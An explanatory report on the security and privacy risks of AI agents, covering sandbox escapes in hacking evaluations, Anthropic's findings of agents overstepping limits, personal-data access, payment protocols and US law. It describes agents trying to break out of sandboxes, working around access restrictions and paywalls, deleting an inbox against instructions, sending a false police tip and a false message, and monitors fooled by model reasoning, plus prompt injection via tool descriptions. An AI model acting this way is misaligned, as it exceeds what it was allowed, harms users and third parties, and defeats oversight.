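Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. It resumed them after adding new protections, and asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to similar practices:

- **Offline by default.** The sandbox may connect only to the model itself. Testers should verify this before every evaluation, which would have caught the mistake in the July incidents.
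- **Internet access case by case.** If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its declared scope.
- **Real-time monitoring.** In Anthropic's own tests, an automated filter looks for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
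- **Solvable tasks.** Testers should confirm that an agent can complete the challenge by permitted means.

Anthropic has also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. The change was part of a security effort that began in April, most of which came before the July incidents. Anthropic explains that its models had become attractive targets for attackers and that its own use of agents had outgrown its controls. It admits that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

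OpenAI is limiting outbound traffic from its research clusters to approved destinations. Technical controls now block high-risk work from reaching the internet, whether directly or through another service, the route the agents used in July. High-risk work that needs web content can get it only from a cached service. Other research projects can fetch live pages with case-by-case approval from OpenAI.

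OpenAI now also expects staff responding to a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed a much better reason to let the run continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

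AISI already used finely tuned network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its hacking tests. Staff must justify internet access rather than treat it as the default. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. Its earlier monitoring was general security software, which sent an alert only after data had begun to leave.

These restrictions have drawbacks. OpenAI accepted that its first emergency controls would slow research. AISI had allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and an offline test may underestimate what a model could do in the real world.

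Taking away internet access can also lead agents to misbehave. In May, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. The agent tried to break out of its sandbox through the package service. Testers who move a task offline therefore need to check that an agent can still complete it, or they may give the agent a reason to attack the sandbox.

### The October report

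The July incidents all came from hacking tests, where the prompt tells the agent to attack something. Anthropic then found milder problems in more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups them into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have
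- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's page-fetching tool

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that the agents were working on tasks that involved finding things online, and that one of them sent the Philadelphia police false information about a murder. Anthropic found the cases in a review of its models' activity that it had begun in July. Сизов takes this as a sign that the company knew too little about what its software was doing in real time. Anthropic said that its alignment training, which teaches a model to behave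 as its developers intend, was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer.

An agent that only has to look something up rarely needs to submit a form, so restricting it to fetching pages would probably have prevented the false tip. The link-shortening cases are harder to prevent this way, because a shortener gives a page a second address that an address-based limit may not cover. A fee or token requirement on the restricted data shows that the site's owner wants to limit access, even if an agent finds a way around it.

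Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those unrelated to hacking. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the evaluations will stay offline until the company can guarantee control of its agents. This restriction was much broader than the August measures, which still allowed some tests with internet access. It did not affect customers, who could still use Claude on the web.

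### Do the lessons apply to released products?

Most people will never use a model configured as it was in these tests. Released products have filters against cyberattacks, instructions to stay within bounds and, in some cases, a second model that reviews actions before they run.

The companies' own tests suggest these safeguards make a large difference. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the software and instructions that Codex normally uses, and the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them.

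Newer models also do better, though not well enough to rely on without safeguards. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the lower figure because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

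It is easier to show that a safeguard would have stopped a known attack than to show that it will stop a new one. A monitor that relies on an agent's own explanation can also repeat the agent's mistakes. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it read the model's reasoning and accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

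The rates of attack in these tests are a poor guide to everyday use. Hacking tests reward persistence and ask the agent to break into things, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. The habit of working around obstacles seems more likely to carry over to everyday use, since Claude also did this when it was only looking for information. Cyber filters are a weaker defence against this habit because they are designed to recognise hacking, and a false tip typed into a public form doesn't look like hacking.

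## Access to personal files, email and accounts

Access to files and accounts determines which data an agent can send over a network, and what it can damage without sending anything. Developers widened this access in stages, from text that users pasted into a chat to uploaded files, connected accounts, chosen folders and whole computers. Many products now offer several of these at once.

### From pasted text to connected accounts

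At first, ChatGPT's users chose every word the model received. Someone who wanted help with an electricity bill could copy the text into the chat and leave out the account number. The model had only a copy, so it couldn't change or delete the original.

In July 2023, OpenAI let all paying ChatGPT subscribers upload files, and Anthropic's Claude website began accepting documents. An uploaded file is still a copy, but people rarely reread a long document before uploading it or check it for comments and hidden text.

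A connected account lets the assistant fetch material itself, including messages the user has forgotten about. Google connected its chatbot Bard, now Gemini, to Gmail and Google Drive in September 2023. Such connections usually rely on OAuth, a standard for delegated sign-in, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without giving it their password. With a mailbox, it works like this:

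1. The assistant's website sends the user to the email provider's own sign-in page, along with a list of "scopes", the kinds of access it wants.
2. The user signs in there, and the provider displays the scopes.
3. If the user agrees, the provider sends the assistant a short-lived code, which the assistant's server exchanges for a token.
4. The assistant presents the token with each request, and the provider refuses anything outside the scopes.

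The provider can now tell the assistant from its customer, and the customer can cancel the token without changing the password. But scopes are often broad. Gmail's read-only scope covers the whole mailbox, and none is limited to messages from a single sender. On the electricity errand, the assistant's own software would have to limit it to the supplier's messages.

Read-only access to a mailbox can also put the user's other accounts at risk. Websites send password-reset links and sign-in codes by email, so an agent that can read email and open web pages could take over those accounts.

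OAuth determines whether a service will accept a request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, standardises how an assistant finds out what a service can do and asks for it. Previously, developers had to write a separate connector for each pair of assistant and service, so ten assistants and a hundred services could need a thousand connectors. With MCP, developers add support for the protocol once for each assistant and once for each service. An MCP server is a program that gives the assistant a list of tools and runs the ones it calls. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, so the same server could work with competing models.

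MCP made it easy to connect many services to one assistant, and their permissions can combine in ways the user never considered. For example, if a user lets an assistant read their email and separately lets it post in their company's chat, the assistant can copy email into the chat. A malicious MCP server can also plant instructions in its tool descriptions, which the model reads.

An agent that works through a logged-in browser uses the same pages as a person, so it doesn't need OAuth or MCP, and no list of scopes limits it. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's agent mode, they found no way to set permissions for its remote browser.

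### Folders and whole computers

Programming agents normally work on original files. Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. It edits files and runs commands in the folder where the user starts it. Claude Cowork brought the same approach to office work in January 2026. A user could choose a folder of receipts, for example, and ask for a spreadsheet of expenses. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo an agent's mistakes, but people often have no earlier versions of their tax papers or family photographs.

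On a Mac, the operating system helps enforce folder limits. Since macOS 10.15, released in 2019, apps have needed the user's consent to open files in folders such as Documents, Downloads and Desktop, according to Apple. A broader setting, Full Disk Access, gives an app access to system files, mail, messages and browsing history.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users* describes a technology columnist's report in September 2026 that Muse, a personal agent Meta had just launched, had read his private messages without explicit permission. Meta denied it. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes testing the claim by adding code to another Mac app to try to read the Messages database. macOS blocked the attempt because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. When Reece tried to go through a second app that did have it, macOS asked the user for permission to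 let the first app control the second.

The test makes it unlikely that Muse bypassed the operating system, but it doesn't rule out that the columnist had granted access earlier and forgotten. Muse said it had read the columnist's notifications, but Reece believes the model made up this explanation. Checking the computer's settings would be a more reliable way to investigate than asking the agent what it had read.

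Apple has since tightened these settings. On 2 October 2026, it announced that users would be able to grant Full Disk Access only "with very explicit user action", according to *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the November update combined stronger warnings with app-by-app permissions. The app-by-app permissions will probably help more, because a warning does little for people who have no narrower option that would still let them complete their task.

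### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can act without waiting for a prompt. Its developer released it in November 2025, and it was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. It can work with local files, run commands, and use the owner's email, calendar and other accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that it is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. Pirch and colleagues report that by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub and had more than 100 publicly catalogued security flaws, five of them critical.

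Owners configure OpenClaw through a web-based control panel. In late January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, warned that a quick search had found hundreds of these panels exposed to the internet. According to Krebs on Security, O'Reilly found that a misconfigured panel let strangers read every credential the agent used and months of private messages. They could also message the owner's contacts as the owner and change what the owner saw through the agent.

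Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, counted more than 21,000 exposed installations on 31 January. Many panels still required a secret token, so a stranger couldn't have taken over all of the agents. Part of the problem was that the software trusted any connection from the same computer. Some owners had put the panel behind a program that forwards outside traffic, so every visitor seemed to be connecting from that computer.

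An attacker who found an open administration page didn't need to trick the model. Leaving such a page open is an old mistake, but here the page belonged to a program that had the credentials for most of the owner's accounts.

OpenClaw could also do damage without an attacker. In late February, Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting Yue's inbox anyway. Yue messaged it from a phone to stop, but that didn't work, and Yue had to run to the computer. Yue later explained that the mailbox was so large that the software had condensed the conversation to make room, losing the instruction. An access token that allowed reading and labelling but not deleting would have prevented the deletions even without the instruction.

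Many of OpenClaw's weaknesses have known remedies. Pirch and colleagues tested OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that all four enforced file limits at the same privilege level as they processed incoming text, so an attacker who gains control of the text processing may also be able to bypass the limits. Operating systems have long separated such functions, and the researchers think agents could do the same. They found that running one of these agents securely currently takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration, which may be difficult for people attracted by an easy installation.

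### Why consent to access is not consent to use

Someone who connects a mailbox has agreed to let the assistant read it. They may not have decided whether it can quote one friend's message to another, remember a diagnosis a year later, or share what it learns with the company that trains the model. OAuth can't restrict these uses, because the email provider has no control over a message after delivering it to the assistant.

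Developers do offer users some choices. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that users choose whether Muse can only read their email or also send it. A separate program called Sentinel checks everything that Muse tries to send to the internet. Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta also keeps conversations with Muse away from its advertising systems, but it may use them to train its models unless users opt out.

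Withdrawing an AI agent's access may not remove the data it has already collected. In KSL's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press story, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out that an agent connected to a credit card can take in all its past transactions within seconds. Disconnecting the card doesn't take back what the agent has read. Users of OpenAI's "dots", a line of always-on assistants, can stop them from sharing memory with ChatGPT, but this doesn't automatically delete what the dots have already received.

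### Contextual integrity

The philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy helps to separate access from use. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) argues that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from, and is not the same as secrecy or complete control over one's information. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

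The theory describes any transfer of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition of transfer. Nissenbaum calls the last the "transmission principle", which covers terms such as "in confidence", "with consent" or "because the law requires it". Changing any one of the five can make an acceptable transfer unacceptable.

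The table applies the theory to a passport number and to a September 2026 case in which Muse gave a buyer its user's home address.

| | Airline | Unknown travel site | Marketplace buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The traveller's agent | The traveller's agent | Muse, through the seller's account |
| Recipient | An airline the traveller has booked with | A site the agent found while comparing prices | A stranger who made an offer |
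| Subject | The traveller | The traveller | The seller and anyone living there |
| Type of information | Passport number | Passport number | Home address |
| Condition of transfer | The international booking requires it | The site asks for it before showing a price | The seller has agreed to the sale and knows when the buyer is coming |

A rule that the agent may read the passport file treats the first two cases alike. The sender, subject and type of information are the same in both, so only the recipient and the condition for sharing it can distinguish them. Checking the recipient alone isn't enough, because the airlines-only rule that Michael and Roesner describe would let an airline have the passport number even for a marketing survey. A better rule would release the number only to a company the traveller has chosen, and only when a booking requires it.

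Software can check part of that rule, such as whether the traveller approved the company and whether a booking exists. It can't rely on the travel site for the answers, because the operator of an unknown site can claim to be an airline's partner and to need the number immediately.

### Muse and the home address

Matt Robb, who makes online content in Toronto, asked Muse to sell a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a sale and gave the buyer Robb's address. The buyer came late at night, and Muse sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb learned about the visit only afterwards.

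It was unclear at first whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that David Singleton of Meta promised to investigate and said that, in similar reports, Muse had always turned out to have followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. KSL later reported that Robb had chosen "always allow" when he first let Muse use his Marketplace profile. He had also put his pickup address in a template for replies to buyers, but he had expected Muse to check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

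Sellers routinely give buyers a pickup address, and Robb had supplied his for that purpose. Four of the five parameters of the disclosure were normal for a Marketplace sale. The problem was the condition, because Robb didn't know that he had sold anything or that someone was coming. He would have found out when Muse asked for permission, but "Always allow" removed that step. Muse probably stayed within its permissions but still broke the norm that makes it acceptable to give a seller's address to a stranger.

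A narrower permission could have let Muse answer questions and negotiate freely, but made it ask before sending the address. This would have added one tap per sale for Robb, at the step where a mistake could bring a stranger to his home.

Contextual integrity doesn't cover everything that went wrong. "Yep, I'm here!" was objectionable because it was false, whatever information it revealed. Muse also seems to have suggested that Robb would sell another item for $100 less than his minimum, and Meta acknowledged the pricing error. The theory can be hard to apply even to transfers of information, because people disagree about norms and have few settled ones for AI agents. Nissenbaum allows a new practice to depart from an old norm if it serves the setting's purposes better, but a model may judge this badly.

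### Recall and other people's privacy

Robb had some say in what Muse could do, but the buyer, whose messages Muse also handled, had none. Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024, brought this problem to public attention even though it doesn't take actions as an agent would. It saves a picture of the screen every few seconds and makes the pictures searchable, so users can find things they have seen before.

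Microsoft had planned to turn Recall on by default on a new line of computers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont then found that an early version stored text from its screenshots in an unencrypted database, where malicious software running under the user's account could read it. On 7 June 2024, Microsoft announced that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that opening it would require a face, fingerprint or PIN check. A week later, the company postponed the release. It released a revised version, with encryption and a filter for passwords and card numbers, to testers in November 2024 and to the public in April 2025.

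The changes made the data Recall stores much harder to steal and let the computer's owner decide whether to turn Recall on. They did less to protect other people whose information appears on the owner's screen. For example, if one person in a conversation uses Recall, it can keep a screenshot of a message that the sender had set to disappear.

Signal, an encrypted messaging service, responded in May 2025 by making its windows appear blank in screenshots on Windows 11, which kept them out of Recall. Signal used a feature designed to stop people from copying films, because Microsoft hadn't given app developers a proper way to opt out. The block can interfere with screen readers and other accessibility software, so Signal lets users turn it off.

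Meredith Whittaker, Signal's president, argues that agents with access to the whole operating system are a greater threat. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2025, she described an agent that finds a concert, buys tickets and tells the user's friends. It would need something close to an administrator's control over the user's browser, payment card, calendar and messages. It would also have to read the messages unencrypted, and a powerful model would probably process them on a company's servers. Encryption protects messages only as they travel between devices, so an agent on the sender's or recipient's device can still read them. Someone who refuses to use agents can therefore still have their messages read by a friend's agent.

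The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, also lists the deep access to personal data that AI assistants need as one of their main risks. It has called for regulation because people can do little to protect themselves by changing a single product's settings.

Developers mostly respond by pointing to their security measures. Microsoft keeps Recall's screenshots on the user's computer and lets users exclude apps and websites. Meta runs each person's Muse on a separate virtual computer that no other user's agent can reach, and hides passwords from the model. It has also promised a version, due by the end of 2026, that encrypts this computer with a key only the user holds. If that works as described, Meta won't be able to read the computer's contents, which would address much of Whittaker's concern about company servers.

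Developers can also argue that recipients have always been able to show messages to other people, and that an assistant barred from reading other people's words would be nearly useless, since almost everything in an inbox comes from someone else. This is a good argument against requiring every sender's consent, but a weaker defence of unlimited access. A friend who forwards a message has chosen to share that one, while an agent may read years of messages to find a restaurant's name.

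Whittaker proposes keeping agents out of an app's data unless the app's developer opts in. That would protect Signal's users, but it would also let a large company shut rival assistants out of its apps for commercial reasons. Limits on how agents use data could protect other people without giving app developers a veto. For example, Meta advertises that Muse can remember the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends out dinner invitations. Few guests would mind this, since any good host would do the same. But they might well object if the agent passed the information to someone outside the dinner or it ended up in a model's training data, since what people eat can reveal their health or religion.

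## Access to money

An agent can cost its user money without access to a bank account, as when Muse seemed to offer Robb's item for $100 less than his minimum. An agent with access to an account can also lose money directly, and how much depends on which of four powers it has.

### Four powers over money

| Power | What the agent can do | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing balances | Read balances and past transactions | Private data leaks | ChatGPT, which some US subscribers could link to their bank accounts from May 2026 |
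| Preparing a payment | Fill a basket or a payment form for a person to approve | The person approves without checking | OpenAI's Operator, from January 2025 |
| Paying within a limit | Pay without asking again, up to an amount or at certain shops | It buys the wrong thing within the limit | Amazon's Rufus, which since November 2025 can buy an item when its price falls to a figure the customer set |
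| Moving funds freely | Send any amount to anyone | It empties the account | Any agent that has its user's banking password or the key to a cryptocurrency wallet |

AI agents started shopping before there were standards for how they should pay. Perplexity, an AI search company, launched "Buy with Pro" in November 2024. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon said in a complaint that the tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed.

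An agent that can only view a bank account may still see enough information for someone to take money from it. In the United States, an account number and the bank's routing number are often enough to set up a direct debit. Some banks therefore give outside apps substitute numbers, which the bank can cancel without closing the account.

### How a payment can carry proof of permission

An ordinary card payment shows that somebody had the card details and perhaps passed a security check, but it doesn't record what the cardholder told an AI agent to buy. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that record. *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* reports more than sixty launch partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal.

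AP2 uses mandates, which are digital documents with a cryptographic signature. Recipients can use the signature to check who signed a mandate and whether it has changed since. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other service that supplies the payment details. Either kind can be "open", setting limits on a future purchase, or "closed", authorising one particular purchase.

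If the user is present, they see the final basket and approve the closed mandates themselves. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also describes what happens when the user wants the agent to buy something later:

1. The agent drafts open mandates containing the user's limits.
2. A "trusted surface" displays the limits, and the user approves them, for example with a fingerprint. This screen must run on ordinary software, without a language model.
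3. The trusted surface signs the open mandates. They include the agent's public key, so a program that steals a copy can't use them without the agent's private key.
4. The user leaves. The agent finds something to buy, and the shop sends it a signed statement of the basket and price.
5. The agent creates closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key.
6. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, compares them, and issues a payment token if the purchase is within the limits.
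7. The shop receives the token and both checkout mandates, and makes its own comparison.
8. The shop's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this basket. It takes the payment and returns a signed receipt.

Both closed mandates contain a hash of the basket, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone changes the basket, the code no longer matches. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires every party to run these checks in ordinary code, even if it uses a language model for other work, because the agent is "a potential attacker".

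In one version of the scheme, the company that provides the agent signs the mandate on the user's behalf. The mandate then proves what the company recorded, and a user who disputes the purchase has to challenge that record.

### Buying shoes for at most $120

Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to buy running shoes for at most $120, from either of two named shops, before Friday. AP2's standard limits require a list of product codes and can't express "running shoes", so the agent has to find acceptable pairs before the user leaves.

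The open checkout mandate then contains the two shops, the product codes and a quantity of one. The open payment mandate sets a maximum of $120, names the same two shops as the only possible payees, and requires payment before Friday. Here is how some purchases would turn out:

| Attempted purchase | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A listed pair at $115, plus $9 for delivery | Fails at the credential provider | The total is over $120 |
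| A pair for $90 from a third shop | Fails at the credential provider | The payee isn't on the list |
| A listed pair, paid for on Friday | Fails at the credential provider | The date is too late |
| Sandals for $60 from a named shop | Fails at the shop | The product code isn't on the list |
| Two listed pairs at $55 each, in one basket | Fails at the shop | The quantity is wrong |
| A basket that changed after the token was issued | Fails at the shop or its processor | The hash doesn't match |
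| A listed pair at $119 when the other shop charges $79 | Passes | The mandate sets a maximum and doesn't require the best price |
| A listed pair, paid for on Thursday and delivered a week later | Passes | AP2 has no standard limit on delivery dates |
| A listed pair that the shop won't take back | Passes | AP2 has no standard limit on return terms |
| The wrong size, because the agent listed the wrong code | Passes | The code matches |

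The credential provider checks the price and the shop checks the goods. This benefits the user because the shop doesn't need to know that they would pay $120. But it also means both mandates should name the permitted shops. If only the checkout mandate named them, an unlisted shop would be responsible for refusing its own sale.

The wrong-size order is the most troubling case in the table because the user approved the list. Each entry has a title and a code, and the agent fills in both. The user will probably read the title, but the shop compares only the code. If the agent puts "size 9" next to the code for a size 6, every check passes and the signed record shows that the user agreed. A trusted surface that looked up each code in the shop's catalogue could catch the mismatch.

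Someone who asks for shoes "before Friday" because they have a race that day means that the shoes should arrive by then, but AP2 can only limit when the payment happens. Developers can define new limits, though every party that has to check one needs software that supports it. A shop that is unsure whether it can meet the user's conditions can also return an error that brings the user back to approve the basket.

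The agent might also buy a pair from each shop. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt failed, but this rule relies on the agent to obey it, and the protocol is otherwise designed not to trust the agent. A credential provider that counts the payments made under each mandate could refuse the second one.

AP2 defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one example in its documentation gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company writes the limit in cents and another reads it as dollars, a $120 limit could become $12,000.

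Mandates protect well against theft by prompt injection. A fake review could steer the agent towards the most expensive item on the list, but it couldn't redirect the money to a stranger.

### Other ways for agents to pay

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, along with a feature for buying things inside ChatGPT. The user sees the basket and confirms the purchase. ChatGPT then gives the shop a payment token that works only at that shop, has a spending limit and expires at a set time. *Protocol Deep Dive* contrasts this protocol, which links a chatbot directly to a shop's checkout, with AP2, which adds mandates on top of existing systems.

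For the shoes, such a token could enforce the $120 maximum and the deadline. It doesn't include a signed list of acceptable shoes for the shop to check. That would matter mainly if the agent were buying without the user confirming the actual basket.

The card networks started with the problem that a shop or bank often can't tell a legitimate agent from a malicious bot. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives a registered agent a substitute card number tied to that agent. Visa announced a similar programme the same month that lets cardholders set limits. In October 2025, Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent signs its requests to a shop's website so that the shop can check whether Visa recognises the agent.

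A complete system needs proof of both the agent's identity and what the user authorised, and the schemes can be combined to provide both. An agent that a shop recognises can still order the wrong size, and even a perfect mandate won't help if the shop refuses all agents.

### Agents in bank accounts

All these schemes depend on the account provider's cooperation. Someone who doesn't want to wait for it can simply give an agent their password.

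On 22 October 2026, Mills reported in *Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* that major US banks had detected outside agents in customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents permission and their login details, but most banks' rules require customers to log in themselves, so the agents didn't have the banks' consent. Mills told CBS News, in *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, that in many cases the bank hadn't had a chance to vet the agent.

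Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside AI agents, according to Mills's sources. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are also restricting them. Most banks have allowed or are moving towards read-only access, which they already give budgeting apps such as Quicken.

The report is good evidence that banks are worried and are changing their rules, but weaker evidence of what the agents did. Mills relied largely on unnamed sources and did not give the number of accounts involved or the total losses. Some agents reportedly appeared to act independently of their users' instructions, but many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity, so some of those users may have asked for what the agent did. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills that the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but that doesn't rule out agents using customers' passwords as instructed.

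Banks have good reasons to object to shared passwords, which usually give an agent all four powers. If attackers hijacked a popular agent, they could reach many people's accounts at the same time. A bank might then have to investigate every payment and refund some.

Customers have a strong case too. The money and the transaction history are theirs, and people have long relied on accountants and relatives to help manage their finances. An agent could especially help someone who finds the bank's website hard to use. It could also move savings to a rival that pays more interest. The bank has little reason to make that easy, and if it can veto every outside helper, it could use that power to protect its business as well as its customers.

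A customer can consent to an agent acting for them, but that doesn't oblige the bank to accept the agent's instructions through a login meant for one person. The bank has much less reason to object if the agent identifies itself and has its own, limited credential. Read-only access is a partial compromise, since it would let an agent check whether the electricity bill has been paid but not pay it.

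Blocking agents without offering an alternative also makes it even harder for banks to tell agents from customers. Agents that openly identify themselves are the easiest to block, so developers have a reason to make their agents look like people.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon in the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Perplexity chose not to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), and Amazon sued the following month.

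Amazon based its case on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction temporarily barring Comet from customers' Amazon accounts. The appeals court put the injunction on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

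On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the three judges that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The reasoning depends on how Comet works:

1. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon.
2. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers.
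3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court treated the user as the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. It noted that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. It found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

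The court said its holding was limited to the facts before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity might control the assistant in a way that counts as access, or whether the company could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, stresses that the ruling concerns agents on a shopper's own machine. With Operator's remote browser, the developer's computers contacted the shop directly. A court could reach a different result for an agent built that way.

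Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the August ruling. On 10 September the court refused to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the ruling stands while the case continues in the district court.

The ruling doesn't give shoppers a right to use an agent on Amazon. Smith wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon soon did so. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's Muse with a message that an unauthorised agent violates conditions Amazon's customers have accepted. The next day it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that also relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

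Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It objects that Meta's Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta hides passwords from the model but could still be storing them.

Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. It offers its own shopping agents, including Buy For Me, which shops across other brands from within Amazon's app, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Requiring agents to identify themselves would meet Amazon's security concern, so security would be a much weaker reason for refusing every identified agent except its own.

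### Who bears the loss in the United States

If the user, rather than the agent, counts as the one accessing a shop's website, the user may also have to pay for the agent's mistakes. US law protects people well against thieves, but much less against helpers they chose.

Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, limits a customer's loss from unauthorised transfers. A customer whose debit card is stolen loses at most $50 if they report the theft within two business days of discovering it, and at most $500 after that. Customers who don't report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of the bank sending a statement can lose everything taken after those 60 days.

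A transfer is unauthorised under this rule if someone other than the customer starts it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit. But if a customer gives someone a card or password, that person's transfers don't count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official commentary applies this even when the person goes beyond what the customer allowed.

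If an agent that has its user's banking password sends $900 to the wrong electricity company, the bank could argue that the agent is the user's tool, so the user made the transfer. Or it could argue that the user gave the password to the agent's developer, so the exception applies. The user may lose under either argument. Telling the bank promptly that the agent no longer has permission would at least protect the user against later transfers.

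Prompt injection is harder to classify. If an attacker uses the agent to steal the customer's password and then logs in, the transfer looks like ordinary theft. If the attacker tricks the agent into making the payment itself, the bank may argue that the customer had authorised the agent to act. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect such transactions to test the limits of consumer protection law. Congress has also taken up the question. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) describes a September session that covered AI agents and new kinds of digital money.

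Credit cards are usually safer for the user. Federal law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, and cardholders can dispute charges for goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed. But a purchase by an agent with real or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised use. If the agent orders the wrong size and the shop sends that size, the user mostly has to rely on the shop's return policy.

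Mandates would make these disputes easier to investigate but would not settle who pays. AP2 leaves dispute procedures to others. A mandate for shoes under $120 would help a user whose agent spent $300, because the credential provider should have refused the payment. But if a user wanted size 9 and signed a list containing the code for a size 6, the signed list would count against them. The user could still try to recover the money from the agent's developer, a possibility the Ninth Circuit left open.

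### Open banking and payment authentication

Regulation E determines who pays after a bad transfer. Open-banking law, which is unsettled in the United States, governs whether a bank has to give an outside service access. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial companies to give consumers their own financial data on request. The act defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for an individual, and companies disagree about which apps that covers.

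In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued rules that would have required banks to share data with authorised apps free of charge. Banks sued, the CFPB decided to rewrite the rules, and in October 2025 a federal judge stopped it from enforcing them in the meantime.

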